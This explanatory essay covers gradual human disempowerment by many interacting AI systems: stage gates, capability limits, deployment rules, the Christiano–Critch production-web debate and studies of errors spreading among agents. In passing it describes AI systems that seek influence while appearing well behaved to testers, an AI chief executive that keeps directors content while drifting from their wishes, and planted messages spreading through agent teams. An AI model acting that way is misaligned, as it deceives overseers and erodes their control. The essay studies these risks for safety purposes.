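# Stage gates, capability limits and deployment rules against human disempowerment by many interacting AI systems

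## What are disempowerment, lock-in and the three proposed safeguards?

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesised process in which people lose lasting influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over the work that keeps those institutions running. Companies, governments and households hand over tasks one at a time, mostly for reasons that make sense to them, but few of them want the combined result. No AI system has to rebel or seize anything for this to happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept and argued that the loss could become effectively irreversible. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

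Three kinds of safeguard might help prevent human disempowerment by many interacting AI systems: checks that someone must pass before AI use expands, limits on what AI systems can do, and rules that tighten with the reach of a deployment. Most work on extreme AI risk has focused on other dangers. Kulveit and colleagues name two, deliberate misuse and a sudden grab for power by a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It is not obvious that safeguards built for one dangerous model also help when the danger comes from many ordinary ones.

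### AI agents and multi-agent systems

A chatbot answers a question and stops. An AI agent works in a loop: it plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, draw the line at this loop and do not count a system without it as an agent. ("Plans" is shorthand here for a pattern of behaviour; it implies nothing about understanding or intent.)

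A large language model does the planning in current AI agents. The software around it turns its output into actions, feeds the results back, and gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser or access to a company's records. This software can also make the agent wait for a person's approval at certain points. An agent's independence therefore depends on the software as well as the model, and two firms using the same model can build agents that differ in how independently they act.

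A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents, with one owner or many, whose outputs or actions affect one another. Agents can do this without exchanging messages, for example when one edits a shared calendar that another reads. Ten running copies of one design count as ten agents because each has its own task and history. Reid and colleagues sort these systems by how much governance the agents share, from one firm's internal tools to unrelated agents interacting on the open internet.

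### Disempowerment

Disempowerment means a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape their lives, whether or not they keep formal authority. For example, a parliament might still vote on a budget but no longer be able to change it, because software runs the tax system and no person knows how to.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three senses of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the shape of civilisation, and it comes closest to the meaning used here. But Bales is concerned with the species, so a world that a single human dictator runs by whim would not count as disenfranchised, even though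 nearly everyone in it would be disempowered in the sense defined above.

Delegating work to a machine does not by itself disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A hospital that lets software schedule its operations has only delegated a task if managers can overrule the schedule, change supplier or go back to scheduling by hand. But if the last person who knew how to do it by hand left years ago and every supplier sells much the same product, managers have little practical ability to use their right to overrule the software.

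Three other things are easy to confuse with disempowerment.

Disempowerment differs from extinction, the death of everyone, because disempowered people could live long and comfortable lives. For example, a population might live on generous payments from an automated economy, where no vote, strike or purchase changes how the economy runs. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could still plausibly end in extinction, since keeping people alive takes resources that people would no longer control. Bales argues that a civilisation which humans do not steer has lost the protection of decision-makers who care whether humanity continues.

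In a takeover, AI systems actively seize power. The usual picture is of one system that copies itself out of its developer's computers and gains control of money, factories and weapons. Bales allows that several systems might do this together, so the seizure is what makes an event a takeover, however many systems take part. Gradual disempowerment needs no moment of seizure, and it might be hard to say in which year it happened.

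Ordinary job loss is narrower than disempowerment. A translator whose clients switch to software loses income and perhaps a career, but she can still vote and organise, and employers and tax offices still depend on people like her. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, so job loss becomes relevant to disempowerment when it spreads so widely that institutions no longer depend on people.

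### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state that has become very difficult or impossible to reverse, even if most people want to reverse it. For example, if a town closes its railway, sells the land and lets developers build houses along the old line, it would struggle to bring the trains back even if every resident wanted them.

Disempowerment concerns how much influence people have, and lock-in concerns whether they can recover it. Either can occur without the other. A state that relied on automated decisions for a decade and then rebuilt its civil service would have experienced disempowerment without lock-in. Many locked-in conventions, such as which side of the road a country drives on, disempower nobody.

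The literature often uses a stricter standard. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "permanent human disempowerment" only when humanity has lost for good both its meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of restoring it. Permanence is hard to observe while events are still unfolding, which is a reason to treat lock-in as a matter of degree. They also divide the route to permanent disempowerment into three steps and require separate evidence for each: the transfer of important authority to AI, the erosion of human agency, and the loss of the means of restoration. Evidence that firms are handing decisions to AI, for example, supports only the first step.

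### One dangerous system, or many ordinary ones

A bank run is the standard example of harm that nobody intends. A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits, so it cannot repay everyone on the same day, even when its loans are sound. If a rumour makes depositors expect others to withdraw, each goes to the bank early for fear that whoever comes last will get nothing. The bank then fails, although no depositor wanted this and each acted sensibly given what the others seemed likely to do. An investigator who interviewed them one by one would find no culprit. The usual remedy, deposit insurance, removes the reason to withdraw first without trying to change the depositors themselves.

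Some AI dangers lie in a single system, and people can find and fix them by working on that system alone. For example, if a model will explain to anyone how to make a nerve agent, testers can discover this by examining the model, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it.

Other dangers are more like the bank run, and testers could miss them even after examining every system involved. Reid and colleagues give several reasons why governing many agents differs from governing one agent many times over. Interaction produces kinds of failure that a lone agent cannot have. Some failures do not break down into the faults of individual agents, so preventing them requires looking at the whole system. And one agent's ordinary mistake can grow as it passes to the next. This last case does not fit neatly into either kind of danger, because the trouble begins in one agent but becomes serious only through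 the others.

Agents also differ from depositors in ways that make the problem worse. They act so fast that a failure can spread through a system before a person has time to step in. Bank customers have different temperaments, but a thousand copies of one agent share any flaw in its design and may all fail in the same way at once.

For gradual disempowerment, "interaction" must include effects that pass through markets, laws and public opinion, as well as messages between agents. Two companies whose agents never communicate can still push each other to replace staff by competing on price. This is part of why Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

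### The three safeguards

A stage gate is a decision point at which a developer or user must produce specified evidence before developing an AI system further or using it more widely. If they fail, they can do more testing and try again.

A capability limit is a cap on how capable AI systems may be, either in general or when used for a given purpose. In its simplest form, the cap applies no matter how well a particular system has behaved.

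A deployment rule sets requirements for an AI system according to its deployment scope, meaning how many people and tasks it reaches, in which domains, with what permissions and with what links to other systems. The requirements for the same software can therefore be light in one setting and strict in another.

An insurer's claims agents show how these differ. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. It is a small multi-agent system under one owner. A planner agent starts the work and a second agent monitors data security. Others check that the policy covers the loss, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises their findings for a human employee, who decides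 on payment. The claims are for less than 500 Australian dollars, and the agents' part takes under five minutes.

Allianz has been exploring the same approach for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. A stage gate would be a check that the project had to pass before expanding from spoiled-food claims to car claims. The project team might have to show how often the agents' recommendations matched the judgement of experienced claims handlers, and how often human reviewers caught errors planted to test them. Allianz has a roughly similar process. It registers every AI use early and assesses the risks at each stage, from design to retirement, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. This process would fully count as a stage gate only if some results stopped a project.

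A capability limit would apply to the underlying model. The insurer or its regulator might allow claims work to use models that can only read documents and compare them with a policy, but not a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) that could also write its own software and negotiate with customers. A government might go further and forbid anyone to train models above a certain capability level, so Allianz could not buy one. Allianz's list of excluded uses, which covers social scoring and reading employees' emotions to assess them, is similar, but it bans particular purposes rather than limiting what a model is able to do.

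A deployment rule would set precautions according to the size and setting of the job. The seven agents would need few precautions to handle claims for spoiled food in one country. But the same seven agents, with unchanged software, could be used to decide disability claims for millions of people, refusing payment with no human involved and taking their evidence from hospitals' agents. The rule might then require human decisions, complete records and an outside audit.

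Allianz already automates claims to different degrees in different settings. Its German pet insurance processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. In November of that year, the company described payout decisions in Nemo, its Australian system, as never automated. Its March 2026 account of Nemo is less clear, because it mentions human handlers only for potential rejections. That may just be a shorter description, but if approvals now go through without a person, a deployment rule would have to treat Nemo as a different deployment.

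The safeguards overlap in practice, and a single law or company policy may well contain all three. For example, a deployment rule could require a person to approve every payout, and a stage gate could require proof that the approvers catch mistakes. If engineers enforce the approval requirement by giving the agents no access to the payment system, they also limit what the system can do. A deployment rule can also trigger a stage gate, for instance by requiring new evidence once the agents handle more than a set number of claims a month.

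Each safeguard can also apply at different scales. A stage gate could depend on the error rate of one insurer's agents, or on how many claims all of a country's insurers could still process if the agents were switched off.

### How widely agents are in use in late 2026

AI agents are common in large companies but still fairly rare elsewhere. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey. At organisations with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their employer was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and "scaling" can mean scaling within a single department.

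Official statistics give a more sober picture, at least for Britain. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. Only a tenth of those users described their use as extensive, and most reported no effect on the size of their workforce.

Few Americans were using AI agents in the spring. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,021 US adults in early March for *Polling on AI usage* (2026). NBC News reported that 8% of AI users had used an agent in the past week, while 49% had used AI to search the web. The share of all adults who had used an agent must be lower still, and the figure is old for this field.

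Systems of agents that companies deliberately connect are less common than individual agents. Reid and colleagues talked to insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and concluded that few organisations were building such systems by mid-2026. The main exception is programming, where commercial coding agents already start teams of worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents can also interact without anyone planning it. Office agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents and calendars, and consumers' personal agents have begun to use companies' customer services.

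## How could people lose influence without any one AI taking over?

The case for gradual disempowerment grew out of two blog posts, one from 2019 about goals that are easy to measure and one from 2021 about competition between firms.

### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected machine learning to widen an existing gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, which suits goals that people can measure easily and soon. For example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and repeat them. Helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, police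 forces might become much better at lowering reported crime without becoming much better at preventing crime.

People would notice and fix some of these problems. If a police force lowered its crime figures by discouraging victims from coming forward, the government could survey victims instead. But as the systems grow more complex, choosing better measures becomes too hard for unaided people. People hand that job to machines too, and judge those machines by something else that is easy to measure. In the end, investors still own shares in profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

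Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slowed this process would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of the post describes a more sudden failure. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. A system that sought influence for its own sake might perform very well, because good performance would earn it more responsibility. Testers who reward good behaviour could also select systems that only appear well behaved. If such systems became common, a war or natural disaster might set off a chain of automation failures from which people could not recover. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

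Both halves assume that developers fail to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its users want. The main disagreement with Critch became whether people could lose influence even if developers solved alignment.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) shifted attention from the AI systems to the competition among the companies that use them. It tells several versions of a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from companies outside it.

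The story starts with software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that rely on it negotiate and deliver faster, and the others lose business. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to trace. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a competition case against the companies, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The story ends with humans going extinct as industry uses up farmland, drinking water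 and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details but keeps the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries must follow or fall behind.

Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means that the process continues when something disturbs one participant, and "agent-agnostic" means that it matters little which participant carries out which step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wanted to keep one friend from going might find it easier to change the whole group's mind than hers alone.

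Replacing one company does not stop the production web. Suppose the directors of a supermarket chain insist on human buyers. If automated rivals negotiate better prices, customers leave, and the chain shrinks until its policy affects few people or new directors reverse it. Shutting down the most aggressive rival would not help much, since other automated firms would pick up its customers. Because competition pushes the industry back towards automation after each disturbance, a remedy has to change the pressure on all the firms at once. Critch wanted researchers to work on this problem as well as on the goals of individual AI systems, and noted that some processes that are similarly hard to disrupt protect society.

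In another of Critch's examples, two countries build software to detect an attack, and each threatens all-out retaliation. In one version the software launches the weapons itself, and in the other it alerts officers who have standing orders to retaliate. A false alarm starts a war in both versions. Human oversight doesn't prevent the war in the second version because the officers' only information comes from the faulty software.

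Critch wrote every version, so their shared ending proves little. The stories are more useful for the mechanism they describe, because people can check whether firms that keep humans in charge lose ground to firms that don't.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues asked why economies and governments serve ordinary people at all. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
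2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may be better than people at earning the reward.
5. Trouble in one institution can make trouble in the others worse.
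6. If they all go wrong together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument that people could lose influence without any one AI taking over depends mostly on the idea that institutions serve people because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues think this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

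In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money by working, and companies make what those people will buy. A café has coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to earn a living. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of the money, their spending has less influence on what companies produce, and strikes are no longer a threat.

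Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it could do nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs appear. Employers would have reason to switch because they can copy software for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules. And once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which makes the takeover more likely. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so several years of good wage figures would not rule out a later collapse.

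People might first lose out to other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that human-AI teams will probably compete with unaided people before autonomous systems do. For example, a newspaper columnist who lets an AI assistant draft everything may publish three times as much as her colleagues. If the drafts also differ from what she would have written herself, the paper fills with opinions that no person quite holds, all published under human names.

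Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need the police and army to follow orders, which limits how badly they can treat people. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on workers, and automated surveillance and weapons could replace many of the police and soldiers who might refuse orders. Elections might go on as before, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

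The main historical evidence for this part comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. These states tend to be less responsive to their people. But Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrived can survive it. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, although most have stopped working. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to grow old, so one group can keep political influence after it is no longer economically useful. It is an open question whether almost everyone could do so at once, and there is no historical example.

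The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as surviving only if people keep passing them on. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to disappear with them, which limited the damage bad ideas could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and read material, so an idea could in principle spread without benefiting the people who hold it.

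Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from model to model through public text. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and the case doesn't show that such patterns could crowd out human culture.

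Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

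### How the checks weaken each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which institutions correct one another can also carry harm. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes. Similarly, a company that profits from replacing its staff has a reason to lobby for rules that let it replace more of them, and more money each year to do so.

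Even a successful correction can move the problem to another part of society. Suppose automation takes most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This could prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for income while it needed their taxes less, so they would lose the bargaining power that came with funding it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who no longer have to worry about whether the economy serves them have to worry more about whether the state does.

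The same thing can happen with culture. A government that protects citizens from manipulative AI-generated media must decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it more control over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power might restrain that government, but it would also make policy more sensitive to whatever shapes public opinion. Redistribution and regulation may still do more good than harm. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue, though they regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps.

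*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a reason why the correction may never start. Governments respond to visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, while the slow decline of people's economic role never becomes urgent enough to deal with. This is plausible, but Sahoo describes a scenario set around 2049, which illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

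In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related accumulative risk hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss, many moderate AI harms slowly weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, according to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Everyone would see that collapse, whereas the economy could be booming throughout the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government worried about collapse would watch how well society absorbs shocks, but this would not show whether its institutions still needed people.

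### Would companies with obedient AI stop serving their owners?

Christiano raised the main objection to the production web in the discussion under Critch's post. He agreed that companies under pressure will automate, trade and invest as efficiently as they can. But a company whose AI does what the shareholders want would do all of this too, and would then pay them the proceeds or spend the money as they wished, so he questioned when it would start using its resources against them. In Critch's stories the companies end up pursuing production for its own sake, and Christiano could not see how this would happen if no person or AI system inside them had that goal. He argued that if food and oxygen ran short, an AI chief executive working for its shareholders would work hard to secure both and would tell the board what was going on.

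Critch described how this could happen through a series of decisions by a company's board. At first the directors meet the AI chief executive regularly and correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to check in less often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, they go ahead because they expect to lose business otherwise. Directors at rival companies do the same. All of them would prefer everyone to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

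Christiano replied that such a system is misaligned because it keeps the directors content from day to day while drifting further from what they really want. This is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. A well-aligned system could work quickly without supervision and still hand back control of the company's resources when the directors asked.

They differed partly over how much small faults matter. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). But the calculation applies only if the shortfalls compound and nobody corrects them. Directors who could inspect and repair the system every month would face a much milder problem, though Critch worries that they would give up the inspections.

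Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it costs a company or country to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. (The loss is nearer a third if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested.) Taxes and wars shift more wealth than that. Critch accepted that supporting people is cheap in the long run but expected a much larger handicap early on, while companies are racing to automate. The production web stories include no estimate of this handicap.

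Another participant argued that governments would step in. A handful could force a slowdown because they have legal and physical power over the companies on their territory. These governments would have a strong motive to stop the competition if honest AI advisers told them it was leading to everyone's death, and they would be few enough to make a deal. Critch was less confident, and estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

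Christiano is more convincing about how the story ends. The production web leads from cheap goods to extinction only if AI systems act against everyone's wishes, including their owners', and competition alone does not explain why they would. Critch showed two narrower but still important things. Owners can have sensible reasons to loosen their own control, and making each AI system more obedient does not by itself help rivals agree to slow down. Neither showed how strong the competitive pressure would be.

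The exchange also leaves most people out. Companies could serve their shareholders faithfully while people with few or no shares lose influence. The argument about need matters most here, because even a company that perfectly obeys its owners has no reason to employ people it doesn't need. The owners themselves may be less secure than they look. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

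### Vague steps, strong assumptions and public resistance

Some forum critics find this account vague. One complained that its defenders seem to assume that a world full of capable AI must go wrong, without spelling out the steps. The critic argued that AI systems might handle complexity and coordinate better than people do, and that inequality could grow without humanity as a whole losing control. The critic wanted defenders to identify something measurable that the outcome depends on.

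Critch's approach offers a partial reply. An economist can predict that a price cap below cost will cause shortages without knowing which shops will run out first. Similarly, someone who knows that competition favours automation can expect more automation without knowing which jobs will go first. But such a prediction is hard to prove wrong, because it is compatible with almost any order of events.

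Kulveit and colleagues suggest some useful measurements, including AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions they make. But nobody knows what levels of these measures would be dangerous, and the paper lists this among the open research questions. For now, the critics are right that the account describes a mechanism of unknown strength more than it forecasts an outcome.

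The argument also depends on several strong assumptions. One is that AI becomes better or cheaper than people at almost everything, because people who remained essential to even a modest part of the economy would keep some leverage. Another is that institutions have served people largely because they needed them. A third is that people's remaining influence is too weak to prevent them from losing the rest.

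Another forum critic thought the scenario required implausibly foolish people. Someone would have to tell a powerful AI system to make as much money as it legally could, despite years of warnings about this kind of instruction. A capable system could also forecast the consequences before anyone went ahead. Others replied that a few careless people might be enough, and the critic answered that sensible people would surely act to make so fragile a world safer. Both sides assumed the danger would come from someone's mistake. But Critch's directors understand the warning and still have a good reason to go ahead, so better forecasts would help them only if their rivals also agreed to stop.

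Other critics think the argument is too optimistic about the present, because they doubt that institutions serve most people even now. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions do so to some degree, and allow that the results may be unjust. If these critics are right, people have less influence to lose to AI, but they also start with weaker means of resisting.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice they were losing influence and still be unable to stop it. They are answering the most common objection, which is that people would intervene once they noticed. Voters who want the state to protect their jobs would face companies that can spend their gains from automation on lobbying and persuasion. A country that acted alone might fall behind the others. Incomes could also rise and public services improve in the early stages, which would make it hard to build a majority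 for intervening.

Jedlička, a philosopher, thinks this underrates people's ability to resist. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out feedback that slows a process down. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

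This criticism of the emphasis is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss votes, protests and regulation mainly to explain how each might stop working. Still, resistance can fail, and a violent conflict might give governments a reason to automate their police and armies sooner. Jedlička argues that the future could branch or reverse in ways that an account of smooth decline leaves out, but does not predict that the resistance would win. Gradual disempowerment is therefore less certain, but still a risk to take seriously.

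### How 272 experts rated multi-agent risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

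For each risk on which they claimed expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts.

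One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risks, which covered conflict or collusion between agents, cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses, and a lack of shared information and trust. Although 109 experts said they had expertise in this category, it was not among the five most severe or the five that the whole panel most often named as a top concern. With pragmatic safeguards, the experts on average put the probability of catastrophe from multi-agent risks between 5% and 10%, as they did for most of the 24 categories.

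Two neighbouring categories rated higher. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, shared the top severity score. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards and about 7% with them. The figures were 18% and 11% for the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI. The experts may have thought that ordinary policy can do more about racing than about concentrated power, though Saeri and colleagues warn that the study's design cannot separate this explanation from others.

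These numbers are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, which had no category of its own. Parts of it fall under multi-agent risks, loss of human agency, inequality and several other headings. Five years is also short for a slow process. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may suit security disasters better than gradual social change. Over-reliance on AI came eighth among the panel's top concerns but only twentieth by severity. The probabilities may also be too high, because specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and worried people may be more willing to take part.

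The experts broadly agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it bear most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks, but multi-agent risks make responsibility harder to assign. Saeri and colleagues give the example of whether companies that supply computing power and data should also be responsible for harm caused by interactions between other people's agents, a dispute that more data would not settle.

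## How do errors spread among AI systems that rely on each other?

Cascading failures were among the multi-agent risks the surveyed experts rated. The simplest case is a chain, in which each AI agent builds on the previous one's output. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and each step succeeds 97% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole job succeeds only about 54% of the time (0.97^20). For 90% of jobs to succeed, each step would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

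Both assumptions affect the result. If later steps catch and repair half of all errors, each step is in effect 98.5% reliable, and the job succeeds about 74% of the time. If all twenty steps tended to fail on the same difficult jobs, fewer jobs would fail overall. But the same tendency does harm when one agent checks another, because the checker is then likely to fail on the same jobs as the agent it checks.

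The calculation also treats every error as equally serious, but a mistake can grow as other systems accept it and build on it, which is called error amplification. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an invented example from a manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent places rush orders for materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions. The later agents do their own jobs correctly, but the cost grows because each makes new commitments based on the wrong number.

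### When an error grows and when it dies out

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how one false claim spreads through a team of agents. The agents work in rounds, and each reads messages from some of the others. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Whether the claim spreads depends on three quantities:

- β is the chance, in each round, that an agent with the error passes it to a given agent that reads its messages.
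- δ is the chance, in each round, that an agent with the error drops or corrects it.
- ρ(A) summarises who reads whom. A is a grid with a row and a column for each agent, with a 1 wherever the row's agent reads the column's agent and a 0 everywhere else. ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of this grid, and it measures how strongly the connections feed an error back into the group. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ(A) is simply that number.

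While the error is still rare, its reach multiplies by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round, so it grows when βρ(A) exceeds δ. Similarly, a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person before recovering.

If five agents all read each other, each reads four others, so ρ(A) is 4. Suppose β is 0.1, δ is 0.2, and each agent starts with a 2% chance of having the error. Its four neighbours add about 0.8 percentage points to that chance (4 × 0.1 × 2%), while correction removes 0.4 points (0.2 × 2%). The chance therefore rises to 2.4%, which is growth by a factor of 1.2. Growth slows later because fewer agents are left to adopt the error, and each agent's chance of having it levels off at about 46%.

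Better correction can reverse this. If δ rises to 0.5, the factor falls to 0.9 and the error dies out. Cutting connections can also work. In a one-way ring, where each agent reads only one neighbour, ρ(A) is 1, so the factor is 0.9 even if δ stays at 0.2.

| Arrangement of five agents (β = 0.1) | ρ(A) | δ | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| All read each other, with better correction | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
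| A coordinator and four workers, who read only the coordinator | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| One-way ring | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The threshold works poorly for a one-way chain. Nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so ρ(A) is 0 and the formula predicts that every error will fade. But an error at the start of a chain can still travel to the end. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a planted codeword reached 92% of the agents in a chain. The threshold shows only whether an error can sustain itself through loops, so the twenty-step calculation is a better guide for a one-way chain.

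Xie and colleagues studied teams of software agents, so applying their terms to public policy is an interpretation, not one of their findings. Checks that find and remove errors raise δ, and narrower connections between systems lower ρ(A). Capability limits could lower or raise β, because weaker agents may produce less convincing errors but may also be worse at spotting errors in what they read.

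Some checks lower β instead. Xie and colleagues built software that splits each message into claims and holds back any that conflict with a record of confirmed claims. In one system, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents with the planted error fell from 80% to 18%, although δ did not rise. Across their tests, the strictest setting raised the share of runs that ended without the error only from 89% to 94%, compared with the lightest setting. It used nearly three times as much text processing for each usable, error-free result.

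### How often agents corrected errors

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran twenty trials for each arrangement. In their preferred version of the model, the estimates ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 for β and from 0 to 0.025 for δ.

These estimates show that text passes easily between agents, but they are weak evidence of how often agents would reject a real mistake. The codeword had no meaning, so it gave the agents nothing to correct, and five rounds left little time for an error to disappear. Taken at face value, a δ this close to zero would mean that agents correct almost nothing, and that an error will grow in nearly any team whose connections form a loop. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

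They also tested something closer to an ordinary office mistake, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's instructions in six widely used systems for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in the sixth 89% had. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. This is better evidence than the codeword. It is still not very strong, because developers train models to follow instructions and the notice looked plausible.

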